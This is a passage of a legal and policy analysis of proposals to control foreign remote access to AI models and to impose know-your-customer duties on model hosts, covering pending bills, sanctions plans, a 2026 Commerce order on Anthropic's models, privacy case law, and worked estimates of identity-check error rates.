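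Congress could close this gap by giving BIS power over remote access, or the president could use IEEPA, which covers services.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The *Remote Access Security Act* (H.R. 2683), introduced by Representative Michael Lawler (R-NY), would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to an item, as it does for exports. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) claims that the bill would cover inference APIs as well as rented chips.

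Most of the definition supports that claim. A foreign person must reach the item through "a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service", from a different location than the item's. Batu's API requests plainly qualify. Unlike the 2024 cloud draft, the bill's definition does not depend on whether the customer can install its own software.

It is harder to say which item Batu would be accessing. It could be the model. The export regulations cover most unpublished software in the United States, even if no specific control applies to it, so a closed model on an American server is probably an item subject to US jurisdiction. It could also be the chip that processes Batu's prompt, but the bill does not explain whether using a chip through another company's software counts as "access" to it. An earlier version, before Congress in 2024, covered access "to use the functions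 of the item", which better describes using an API. But it applied only to items on the Commerce Control List, and no entry on that list clearly covers a finished model.

Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, a law firm's summary, also describes the bill as extending to goods, software and technology. CNAS is therefore probably right that the bill's text could cover model APIs. Controls would apply only if the secretary of commerce first determined that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, and Commerce then wrote them.

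The sponsors had a narrower aim. In the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), they talked mainly about chips and cloud computing. Representative Bill Huizenga summarized the principle as "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either", though he also spoke of restricting China's access to advanced AI technologies generally. Representative Michael Baumgartner said remote access meant access by persons of concern from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, although the text before the House covered any foreign person.

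Baumgartner's description matches the Senate's version. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) (S. 3519) would cover only access from abroad by persons of concern to items on the Commerce Control List through a "cloud infrastructure service", which it defines as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The lead sponsor's office gives servers, processors and storage as examples (Office of Sen. McCormick, 2025). A host that sells only a model's answers would almost certainly fall outside the bill. If the Senate substituted its own text, CNAS's claim would no longer hold.

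The House bill also has an unusual standard of fault, defining remote access as access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Read literally, this describes the foreign user's state of mind, which makes little sense for negligence, so the drafters probably meant the provider's. The definition might then cover a host that accepted any email address, but would not cover one that was deceived despite taking reasonable care. That would come close to a duty to verify customers, and Commerce or the courts would have to decide what reasonable care involves.

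The bill passed the House in January 2026 and went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. Lawler's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), drafted in June, would add the same wording to the annual defense bill. There is no sign that the Senate has passed either version, and both will lapse if neither becomes law before this Congress ends.

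### An emergency order with graduated sanctions

Khawam and CNAS both wanted the president to declare a national emergency over the copying of American models and issue an order under IEEPA, without waiting for Congress. They preferred to increase the pressure in steps, so that Chinese developers would have a reason to stop before the harshest penalties began.

Khawam's plan, published in March, has three phases:

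- Commerce puts DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List and presumes that it will deny licenses, with an exception for discussions of AI safety.
- The president issues the order. American cloud companies may no longer supply the three with computing power for training, and Treasury blocks the individuals and account resellers directly involved in the campaigns.
- If the copying continues, Treasury blocks the three companies and can threaten foreign cloud companies that keep supporting them.

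CNAS drew on this plan but placed more emphasis on the resellers. It proposed imposing blocking sanctions first on the intermediaries in documented campaigns. Chinese developers would initially face a narrower ban on American computing and inference services, and full blocking sanctions if they did not stop. The State Department would tell Beijing and the developers in advance which conduct would trigger sanctions.

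The two service bans differ in how they treat API access. Khawam's second phase would stop a cloud company from renting chips to DeepSeek for training, but would not expressly stop a host from answering DeepSeek's prompts, and copying a model depends on those answers. CNAS's ban explicitly covers inference, so hosts would have to look for the named developers among their API customers. Under Khawam's plan, hosts would first look for blocked resellers and individuals, and only later for the developers themselves.

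CNAS is inconsistent about how much an order could achieve. It first argues that IEEPA would provide immediate authority to ban inference services, but later writes that without the Remote Access Security Act, neither listings nor IEEPA designations could fully stop hosts from processing requests. The first statement is more convincing, because IEEPA sanctions already cover services, including some cloud services to Russia.

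The main legal obstacle is the Berman Amendment. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, explains that the amendment stops the president from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials". A host could argue that a model's answers are informational materials. But Treasury's exception is for materials that already exist, and a model writes its answer only after the customer asks. The government could therefore argue that it was banning a made-to-order service, though a court might not accept the distinction.

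Sanctions could also prompt retaliation. Khawam considered Chinese restrictions on critical minerals the most serious possibility and recommended tying every step to documented conduct and stating clearly how a company could get the pressure lifted. There was little sign of the first phase by the summer. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that BIS had made no additions to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. The two bills on model copying would require either a vote on listing or the listing itself.

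### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce had often used such letters to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese customers. This one required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person anywhere.

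Fortune (2026) reported that the letter also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The export regulations define a foreign person as someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or as a company organized abroad. The letter would therefore treat a Chinese student in Boston as foreign, although the 2024 cloud draft would have treated the same student as a US person.

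The government was concerned about a way to bypass the models' safety controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarizes press reports that an American company told officials that researchers could unlock the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic considered the weakness minor and common to other models. According to LBC, it also objected that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

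The letter did not order Anthropic to verify anyone's identity. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, five Democratic senators later wrote (Office of Sen. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Within hours, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. It also asked Amazon's cloud business to cut off all users in all regions.

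Commerce restored access in two steps. On June 26 it exempted certain "trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos 5, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* reports that the exemption covered a list of organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. This removed the need to check the nationality of each worker at a listed organization.

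On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models. According to the passage quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the withdrawal covers exports and transfers, including those to foreigners inside the country. The senators said the controls had been fully lifted and mentioned no condition about verifying foreign users. But the negotiations were private, and the senators asked Commerce which legal authorities it had relied on for any model changes it requested from a developer.

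OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. At the government's request, it released its next models on June 26 to a small group of partners and told the government who was taking part. No statute required the company to identify these customers to anyone.

### Was answering a prompt an export?

Commerce cited two legal powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found that the models' reported cyber capabilities provided some factual basis for using the second power, but found no precedent for using it against every foreigner in the world.

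To justify the order, Commerce had to show that the models were controlled items and that using one through an API amounted to an export or a "release" of technology. Both points were new. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use something else, and the letter did not specify what that was. BIS had also explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. An API customer never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, as Harvard Law Review's essay points out.

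Commerce could reply that a customer who collects enough answers can copy much of what the model does. The essay has a good response for foreigners inside the United States. Programmers can sometimes work out source code from object code, the version a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the country as an export. The comparison is weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country has long counted as an export. For those users, Anthropic's better argument is that it sent them no code at all.

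Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, raised another theory, also discussed in the essay, that an individual answer might be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. The letter did not rely on this theory. It is plausible for some answers, but it would require a host to monitor what customers ask for as well as who they are, and it would hardly justify shutting down a whole model.

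An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

CNAS published its account of BIS's position ten days before the letter. It accurately described how BIS had read its powers until then, but a host can no longer rely on it. BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler defended the action before Congress in July and, according to S&P Global, said developers now knew the bureau could restrict their models. Yet BIS's old opinions were still on its website at the end of June, and no court is known to have endorsed the new theory. Mayer Brown saw the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that Congress thought BIS needed more authority.

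An Entity List entry alone still might not stop a host from answering a listed company's queries, but Commerce could send the host a letter telling it to stop. A letter about DeepSeek would be easier to defend than the June order because the military-intelligence rule specifically covers China. Commerce would still have to persuade a court that a model's answer is an export.

The order also showed how quickly a ban on foreign users can create a need for identity records. With verified citizenship data, Anthropic might have kept the models running for many individual Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider controls to check users' nationality. Business accounts would be harder to screen, since a host may know which bank holds an account but not the citizenship of the thousands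 of employees who use it. None of the KYC proposals for AI would have required that information.

### A customer check in the November chip rule

Commerce addressed remote access again in a public rule on chips, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS takes comments. It restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

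The rule depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A license is required when a party has "knowledge" that a data center will provide such a company with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. About 760 NVIDIA H100 chips would reach that threshold. Data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must investigate their customers thoroughly, including whether anyone from those countries owns or controls them, even indirectly.

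The rule makes customer checks mandatory without a KYC statute. If Batu wanted to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, the data center would have to identify the holding company's ultimate parent. If that parent were Chinese, the license requirement could apply even though Batu itself is in Singapore. Batu would also have trouble buying the chips, because the rule requires a license for shipments to Singapore and four other countries unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States.

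BIS did this by attaching a condition to chip exports, which it clearly has power to regulate, so it did not have to claim that renting out a chip is itself an export. The Wiley Rein analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that the rule materially narrows BIS's old exception for cloud services but does not entirely overturn it. The new control appears not to cover a host that uses chips in Virginia to answer prompts, whoever the customer is.

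### The burden on hosts and cloud companies

Before either Commerce action, industry groups had complained about the cost of screening under H.R. 8283, the first of the two bills on model copying, particularly for cloud companies. Khawam later accepted in Just Security that the complaint was legitimate. Listing a Chinese developer would require cloud companies, API resellers and model platforms with ties to it to screen their customers and investigate the developer's affiliates. Blocking the developer would also interrupt payments, hosting and licenses.

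Some of those ties are close. The big cloud companies sell access to the accused developers' models, and other American companies have built products on Chinese open-weight models. A host would therefore have to check its suppliers as well as its customers, and it might be unclear whether a company could keep using a model it had downloaded before the sanctions.

Khawam proposed that Commerce and Treasury soften the effect with suitable license policies, time to end existing contracts, and general licenses, which permit a category of transactions without individual applications. These measures would help a company that knows it does business with DeepSeek, but they would not make it easier to discover that an apparently independent customer in Singapore belongs to DeepSeek. A host would still have to ask many innocent customers about their owners to find the few that DeepSeek owns.

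Another complaint about the June order was that it was unpredictable. The five senators argued that developers and customers cannot plan around secret requirements that take effect without notice, and might turn to Chinese models instead. They noted that the share price of a Chinese AI developer on the Entity List roughly doubled after Anthropic's models went offline, although other news could have contributed. At the July hearing, Kessler responded to similar criticism by saying that is-informed letters do not need the interagency review that license applications get, and that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

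As a compromise, Mayer Brown suggested that once the government has identified the technical features that make a model dangerous, BIS could publish them as a temporary entry in its control list. Developers would then know before release whether a model needed a license for foreign users, and could build the checks in advance.

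## Privacy, cost and enforceability

No current bill in Congress goes as far as requiring model hosts to verify all their API customers, keep the records for several years and report suspicious foreign use. Most of the likely objections to such a law have already been raised against similar rules for banks, hotels, websites and cloud companies.

### Anonymous speech

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. She signed some of them only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio law required campaign literature to carry the name and address of the person responsible, and the state elections commission fined her $100. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with her 7–2 in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n* (1995).

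The justices would have upheld the law only if it was narrowly tailored to an overriding state interest. Ohio said it wanted to prevent fraud and libel, but it already had other laws against them, and this rule covered true leaflets as well as false ones. The court accepted that authors may stay anonymous because they fear retaliation or simply value their privacy. It left open whether a state could justify "a more limited identification requirement".

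McIntyre paid a printer to make extra copies. A KYC duty on model hosts would be like making that printer record her name, which is a lighter burden than making her put it on the leaflet. Someone who drafts a leaflet with Claude could still publish it unsigned. But a person who fears the authorities may worry more about the printer's records than about the readers. A host also learns much more than a printer, because people ask AI models about illnesses, debts and marriages without intending to publish anything.

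Supporters of customer checks might cite a more recent case, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, about a Texas law that makes websites verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025), the majority upheld the law under "intermediate scrutiny", which requires a law to serve an important interest without being substantially broader than necessary. Three dissenting justices wanted a stricter test, which requires the government to choose the least restrictive means. Justice Kagan pointed out that a website could sell visitors' details or "be hacked or subpoenaed".

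*Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* shows that the government can sometimes make adults prove something about themselves before they see lawful material. However, the majority relied on this material being unprotected speech when the reader is a child. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case argues that the reasoning cannot extend further because no other kind of speech is protected for adults and unprotected for minors. The Congressional Research Service is less sure, noting that courts could read the opinion as covering laws aimed at other unprotected speech, such as fraud. A lawyer defending checks against fake accounts would surely try that argument.

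I think supporters' better argument is that a customer check need not depend on what anybody says. A law covering all API accounts, or all accounts above a spending threshold, would be content-neutral, and courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to such laws. A law requiring identification only from people who asked about viruses would affect far fewer users, but it would single out a subject and probably face strict scrutiny.

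The general duty might fail even under intermediate scrutiny. A court could easily find it too broad, because it would require everyone who tries a chatbot to identify themselves so that the government can find a few thousand copiers. None of these cases involved an AI model, so a court would also have to decide how far using one counts as speech.

### Who could see the records

The closest precedent for compelled record-keeping is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act in 1974. The challengers argued that a bank forced to keep records was acting as the government's agent and seizing its customers' papers. The court disagreed, because the government could get the records only through existing legal process. It added that banks were suitable record-keepers because they take part in the transactions.

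The American Civil Liberties Union had objected that its bank's records could reveal its members and contributors. The court found the objection premature because the government had not asked for those records. Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that bank customers have no Fourth Amendment interest in the bank's records of their accounts because they gave the bank the information voluntarily.

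Like a bank, a model host takes part in its customers' transactions, so *Shultz* is good support for requiring it to keep names, addresses and payment details. The bank cases are a weaker guide to prompts, which may reveal a customer's illness where bank records may show only that he paid a clinic. A KYC law need not require hosts to keep prompts, but many already keep them for weeks, and a verified name would link those prompts to a person.

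Courts have also become more protective of data that people give to companies. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court limited the rule from the bank cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*. Police in that case had obtained 127 days of a man's phone location records without a warrant. *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, calls it an open question whether the Fourth Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot. A commentary in Best Lawyers argues that the reasoning in *Chatrie*, a Supreme Court case about location data, extends to prompts, although the holding does not.

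The government would still need a lawful way to ask for a host's files. Los Angeles used to let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, and a hotel owner who refused could go to jail for six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down that power because the owner had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. An administrative subpoena, which an officer can issue without a judge, would have been enough if the hotel could contest it. The ruling left in place the duty to keep the register, which nobody had challenged.

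The city had argued that hotels were a "closely regulated" business, for which the rules on inspection are looser. The court had recognized only four such industries in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. AI companies probably would not qualify. A law could therefore make hosts keep customer files but would have to let hosts contest a demand for them, which protects the customer only if the host is willing to object.

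A duty to report customers automatically would bypass that review. In *Shultz*, the court upheld reports on foreign transactions partly because those transactions involved substantial sums and had the greatest potential for evading federal law. Gottheimer's January draft would have made cloud companies report any customer with certain owners, however little the customer spent. That requirement would be harder to defend on the same reasoning, although Congress has wide power over foreign commerce.

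The Stored Communications Act governs most government requests for customer data. Under the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, the government generally needs a warrant for the contents of messages that a communications provider has stored for 180 days or less. It needs only an administrative subpoena for a customer's name, address, session times, assigned network address and payment details, and it doesn't have to tell the customer.

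Such a subpoena may currently produce an invented name. If hosts verified their customers, it would usually produce a real one, so a KYC law would make the subpoena more powerful without changing the rules on access. The government can't use such a subpoena to get a passport scan or a list of a company's owners. For those, it would presumably need at least a court order, which requires specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation.

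It is also unclear how the act applies to AI companies, because it covers only two categories of provider, which Congress defined in 1986. Stanford CIS (2026) examined a warrant affidavit that seemed to treat ChatGPT prompts as protected contents but did not specify which category OpenAI belonged to. The agent who wrote it may have copied the wording from an affidavit about email. If an AI company belonged to neither category, the act would not protect its customers' prompts, and those customers would rely on Fourth Amendment law, which is unsettled.

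Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* describes the first known federal warrant requiring OpenAI to identify an unknown user from their prompts. Supporters and opponents of identity verification would both cite the warrant to support their position on whether hosts should know their customers.

### An age check without a name

Supporters can answer part of the privacy objection by having hosts collect less data. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), or GUARD Act, is a useful comparison because it would require companies to establish only whether a user is an adult.

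The Senate Judiciary Committee's version, reported on May 11, 2026, would ban minors from "AI companions", chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship or an emotional interaction with the user. Anyone using one would need an account, and the company would have to freeze existing accounts until it had verified that their users were adults, which would require more than a typed birth date.

The chatbot company could examine an identity document. It could also rely on age information from the user's bank, operating system or app store if one of them had already seen a verified document. The app store could tell the company that the user is over 18 without giving a name. The bill would let the company collect only the minimum personal data necessary, prohibit it from sharing or selling the data, and let it keep the data no longer than reasonably necessary. The civil penalty could reach $250,000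 per violation.

| | GUARD Act, as reported | A general KYC duty on hosts |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must establish | That the user is an adult | Who the customer is and, for a company, who owns it |
| Can somebody else vouch for the user without giving a name? | Yes | No |
| Retention | No longer than reasonably necessary | Several years |
| Sharing | Prohibited | Reports to the government |

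Even this lighter check drew strong objections. In Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids*, a strategist at the advocacy group Fight for the Future called the bill "a Trojan horse for universal online ID checks". The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that the bill could require age checks even for search engines that use AI. These criticisms apply to the bill's original text, which covered every user of an AI chatbot. The committee's version requires age checks only for companion chatbots, though a general chatbot that responds warmly to a user's troubles might still count as one.

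The GUARD Act would do very little against fake accounts, because a reseller can supply as many adults as it needs. But hosts could adapt its method by having a bank or an app store confirm that an applicant is a real person who has not already opened an account with that host. The host could then limit each person to one account without learning anyone's name, and investigators with a court order could ask the bank or app store who holds an account. This would make fake accounts more expensive, but it would not reveal who owns a company.

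### Narrower duties

Congress could also require identity checks for fewer customers. Los Angeles, for example, required hotels to check photo identification only for guests who had no reservation, paid cash or stayed less than 12 hours.

| Customers covered | What helps in court | How a copier could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign customers only | Congress has wide power over foreign commerce | Claim to be American |
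| High-volume customers only | Most people would not have to identify themselves | Spread the requests over many accounts |
| Organizations only | Companies have weaker privacy rights than individuals | Sign up as students or other individuals |

A duty limited to foreigners would be the easiest to defend, and foreigners outside the United States generally cannot rely on the First Amendment. But a host would still have to ask Americans for proof, as with Commerce's cloud rule, because otherwise a foreign copier could claim to live in the United States.

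Requiring identification only above a set volume of use would spare nearly all ordinary users, but it would also have missed most of the accounts that Anthropic reported, which averaged about 670 exchanges each. If a host had to identify anyone who sent 10,000 prompts, copiers could collect 16 million answers through about 1,600 accounts that each stayed just under the limit. The copiers in Anthropic's report had 24,000 accounts. To catch them, the host would have to add up the use of accounts that seemed to belong together, and by then it would already have found the campaign.

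Verifying only organizations would cover Batu Analytics, the fictional Singapore company, but not a graduate student. In *Shultz*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated an older ruling that companies and associations have no "unqualified right to conduct their affairs in secret". Business customers also tend to have registration papers ready. But Anthropic found that people often exploited educational accounts, and a reseller that can recruit students doesn't need a company to get access.

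Each limit makes the law easier to defend but also easier to avoid. Congress could require routine checks on organizations and closer checks on any accounts whose behavior looks coordinated. Most individuals would then not be checked, but the host would still have a reason to question a group of supposed students who all sent the same template.

### The cost to small companies

Identity checks have fixed costs, such as writing a program, training staff and answering the regulator. If large, these costs would favor big companies. In a hypothetical case where they came to $2 million a year, the cost per customer would be 20 cents for a host with 10 million customers and $100 for one with 20,000.

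Commerce assumed $39 for a manager's time when it estimated the cost of its cloud rule. If each identity check cost that much, verifying a customer who pays $20 a month would use up nearly two months of revenue, and verifying someone who wanted $5 of API credit would cost almost eight times the sale. A specialist verification service would surely be cheaper, but a small host might stop offering trial accounts even if each check cost only a few dollars.

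A duty limited to frontier models would not directly cover most small developers, because few of them run such models. It could still affect companies that build products on those models. A three-person company selling a tutoring app might have to identify every pupil if the law required each model host to know the final user. Limiting the duty to direct customers would probably matter more to small businesses than any exemption based on a developer's size.

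A thorough KYC check would also worry start-ups, which often buy API access from companies they hope to compete with, because they would have to disclose their owners and purpose to a future rival. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes Elon Musk's testimony that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI models to some extent and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". A host could use its customer files to keep out an American competitor as well as to stop Chinese copiers.

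Sokhansanj warns that poorly targeted rules against distillation could keep legitimate open models out of the market and concentrate power in a few companies. He mainly opposes giving developers new property rights in their models' answers. But he wants developers to find fraudulent accounts and the networks that disguise who is using a model, so his argument supports a narrow identity check better than no check.

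Supporters can reply that most large customers already give a host their company details to get a contract and an invoice. They can also point to June 2026, when Anthropic switched off two models for everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign. A business that depends on a model might reasonably prefer showing its registration papers once to losing the model overnight. This argument works best for large customers and will not persuade someone who only wants to try an API for an afternoon.

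### Customers who can go elsewhere

A host that requires an identity check loses more business when customers have a good alternative, and the alternatives are now very good. Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) estimated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

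If Batu didn't want to disclose its owners, it could download Kimi, which is about three months behind the frontier. That gap would hardly matter for translating manuals. An American host would lose the sale and the ability to see what Batu was doing, because nobody can monitor a model that runs on the customer's own machines. A foreign customer who didn't want to run a model could buy access to Kimi from a host outside the United States.

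Benchmarks may overstate how capable open-weight models are, and businesses also choose suppliers for reasons such as reliability, support and security. Nobody seems to have measured how many API customers would leave because of an identity check, but some might, since open-weight models are only three months behind closed ones.

The gap is larger for some dangerous abilities. In "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A hacker turned away by an American host could therefore expect to download an equally capable model about half a year later. Supporters of checks can fairly argue that this delay is worth having, because companies could use a new model to find and fix flaws in their software before the same ability became free to everyone.

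This suggests checking identity only for the newest and most capable models, and ending the check when open-weight models match them. A fixed threshold would go out of date quickly. If Raschka's three-month lag holds, a model that led the field in early December 2026 will have an open-weight equal in early March 2027, and an identity check on it will then achieve very little. A moving threshold would be harder to write into law, but it would inconvenience customers only while they had no open-weight equivalent to switch to.

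Supporters also point out that Kimi comes from Moonshot, one of the three companies that Anthropic accused of using fake accounts. If copied answers helped Moonshot catch up, weak checks at American hosts helped produce the competitor that now makes strict checks expensive. How much the copied answers helped is still unknown. Kimi would remain available if checks were introduced now, but they might slow its successors.

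In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, a commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado suggests working with allies such as Britain, Japan, Canada and France, since people copying a model can send their requests through almost any country. Shared rules would also reduce the number of places where a customer could buy a comparable model without an identity check, but they would not affect models that anyone can download.

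### How many accounts a check would catch

Suppose a host has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, the number Anthropic counted behind the three campaigns. The rest of the example is assumed, because no host has published the error rates of its checks.

If 24,000 of a service's 1 million accounts are fraudulent, an identity check that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest accounts will flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 9,760 honest ones. About a third of the flags will be wrong. If resellers respond by borrowing real people's identities, the catch rate might fall to 20 percent. The check would then catch only 4,800 fraudulent accounts but still flag 9,760 honest ones, so about two-thirds of the flags would be wrong.

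| Assumptions | Fraudulent accounts caught | Honest accounts flagged | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million accounts, 90% catch rate | 21,600 | 9,760 | 31% |
| 1 million accounts, 20% catch rate | 4,800 | 9,760 | 67% |
| 10 million accounts, 20% catch rate | 4,800 | 99,760 | 95% |

The last row has the same number of fraudulent accounts among ten times as many customers. The check is as accurate as before, but it wrongly flags many more people because there are many more honest customers. At a very large host, nearly everyone flagged by a fairly accurate check could therefore be innocent.

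The host could ask a flagged user for another document instead of banning them. If each review took the 20 minutes that Commerce assumed, clearing all the flags in the first row would take about 10,500 hours, or roughly five people's work for a year. A large company could easily afford that. The burden would fall more on honest users, since some would lose access while they waited and a few would never manage to prove their identity.

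The check also hinders the copiers it misses. To collect 16 million answers from the 2,400 accounts left after a 90 percent catch rate, they would have to send nearly 6,700 prompts from each, ten times the earlier average, which the host would be more likely to notice. If they used borrowed identities, they would keep 19,200 accounts and need only about 830 prompts from each, not much more than before.

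Copiers can replace the accounts they lose, so the effect of an identity check depends heavily on the price of a borrowed identity. At an assumed $20 each, 24,000 new identities would cost $480,000. One reseller claimed to handle more than $1 million of API use a day, and a business of that size could pay $480,000 occasionally but not every week. The check would therefore do copiers lasting damage only if the host found the new accounts quickly.

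Identity checks might also make it easier to prosecute people who help others copy AI models. Breaking a website's terms of use is generally not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But Sokhansanj describes a case in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who violated the act by using others' credentials to get past a public website's login. The same reasoning might apply to someone who used a borrowed identity to get past a model host's identity check. Such a case would be hard to bring against a developer in Beijing, but a reseller's recruiters in the United States could face prosecution.

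### Watching what accounts do

Someone trying to copy a model can pass an identity check with a student's borrowed passport, but they would still send the same prompts. Monitoring prompts can therefore catch copiers whom the identity check missed, and it can also help the host decide which customers to check.

Suppose the host with a million accounts first looks for suspicious patterns of use, which flags 80 percent of the fraudulent accounts and 0.5 percent of the honest ones. The host would ask only 24,080 customers for documents, 4,880 of them honest. If the identity check then caught 20 percent of the flagged fraudulent accounts and wrongly failed 1 percent of the flagged honest ones, it would catch 3,840 and wrongly fail 49.

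The host would catch 3,840 fraudulent accounts, compared with 4,800 if it checked everyone, but it would wrongly flag only 49 accounts instead of 9,760. This calculation assumes that the two methods' mistakes are unrelated, which may not be true in practice. For example, a research group that sends thousands of similar prompts from a country with unfamiliar identity cards could easily fail both checks.

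The other 15,360 suspicious accounts would pass the identity check because their papers were genuine. The host could still limit or close them because of their behavior, so in this example it would rely mostly on monitoring. Identity records would help afterward, for example by showing that 300 of the passports belonged to students at the same two universities.

Monitoring also intrudes on privacy, since the host or its software has to read users' prompts. A host that asks fewer people for passports may have to monitor more people's prompts. Most hosts already monitor for abuse, so the added intrusion may be small, but a law requiring monitoring would raise harder constitutional questions than voluntary monitoring does.

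Hosts could also do better by working together. Sokhansanj reported in July that companies could share some threat information under an antitrust exemption for cybersecurity, which Congress had extended only to September 30, 2026. Maldonado wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write standards for detecting copying, limiting abusive API use and tracing who was responsible. Published standards might also give honest customers a way to show that they were flagged by mistake.

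### The evidence from banking

Banks have had to keep records on their customers since the early 1970s, so their experience is the best available evidence on how a know-your-customer (KYC) duty works in practice. Much of that evidence concerns whether banks complied and what it cost them. The amount of crime the duty prevented is harder to measure, because nobody can count the criminals it deterred from opening an account.

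According to the *Shultz* opinion, Congress imposed record-keeping duties on banks after learning that some larger banks had stopped photocopying checks, which left investigators without evidence. Most of the new rules only required banks to keep records that most of them had kept voluntarily. A law for model hosts would be more demanding, because hosts would have to collect proof of identity that many have never requested.

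Treasury also narrowed its rules early. It first wanted banks to copy every check, but it limited the requirement to checks over $100 after a task force consulted the industry. That threshold and the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash kept many ordinary payments out of the records. But customers learned to keep their cash transactions under $10,000, much as someone trying to copy a model would spread requests over several accounts.

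Congress had worried from the start that people would move their money to foreign banks in countries with strict secrecy laws, so it required Americans to report their foreign accounts. A similar requirement for AI would work only to a limited extent. An American company could report that it uses a foreign host, but a Chinese developer would have no reason to report anything.

Banks complied poorly before 1985, as Egan and Heim described, which is good evidence that a duty on model hosts would need real enforcement. Reports rose after the first big penalty, but that is weak evidence that they were useful, because a bank that fears a fine has an incentive to report customers who have done nothing wrong. A host would have the same incentive, and might well refuse foreign customers if checking them properly cost more than they paid.

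US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022, which shows how expensive a compliance system can become. That figure covers much more than identity checks, so it does not predict what AI companies would spend. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 justified its records by their "high degree of usefulness" in investigations, but this was Congress's judgment, not a measurement. Congress could get better evidence about AI by first requiring verification for a small group of customers and making hosts count how many of the people they flagged turned out to be honest.
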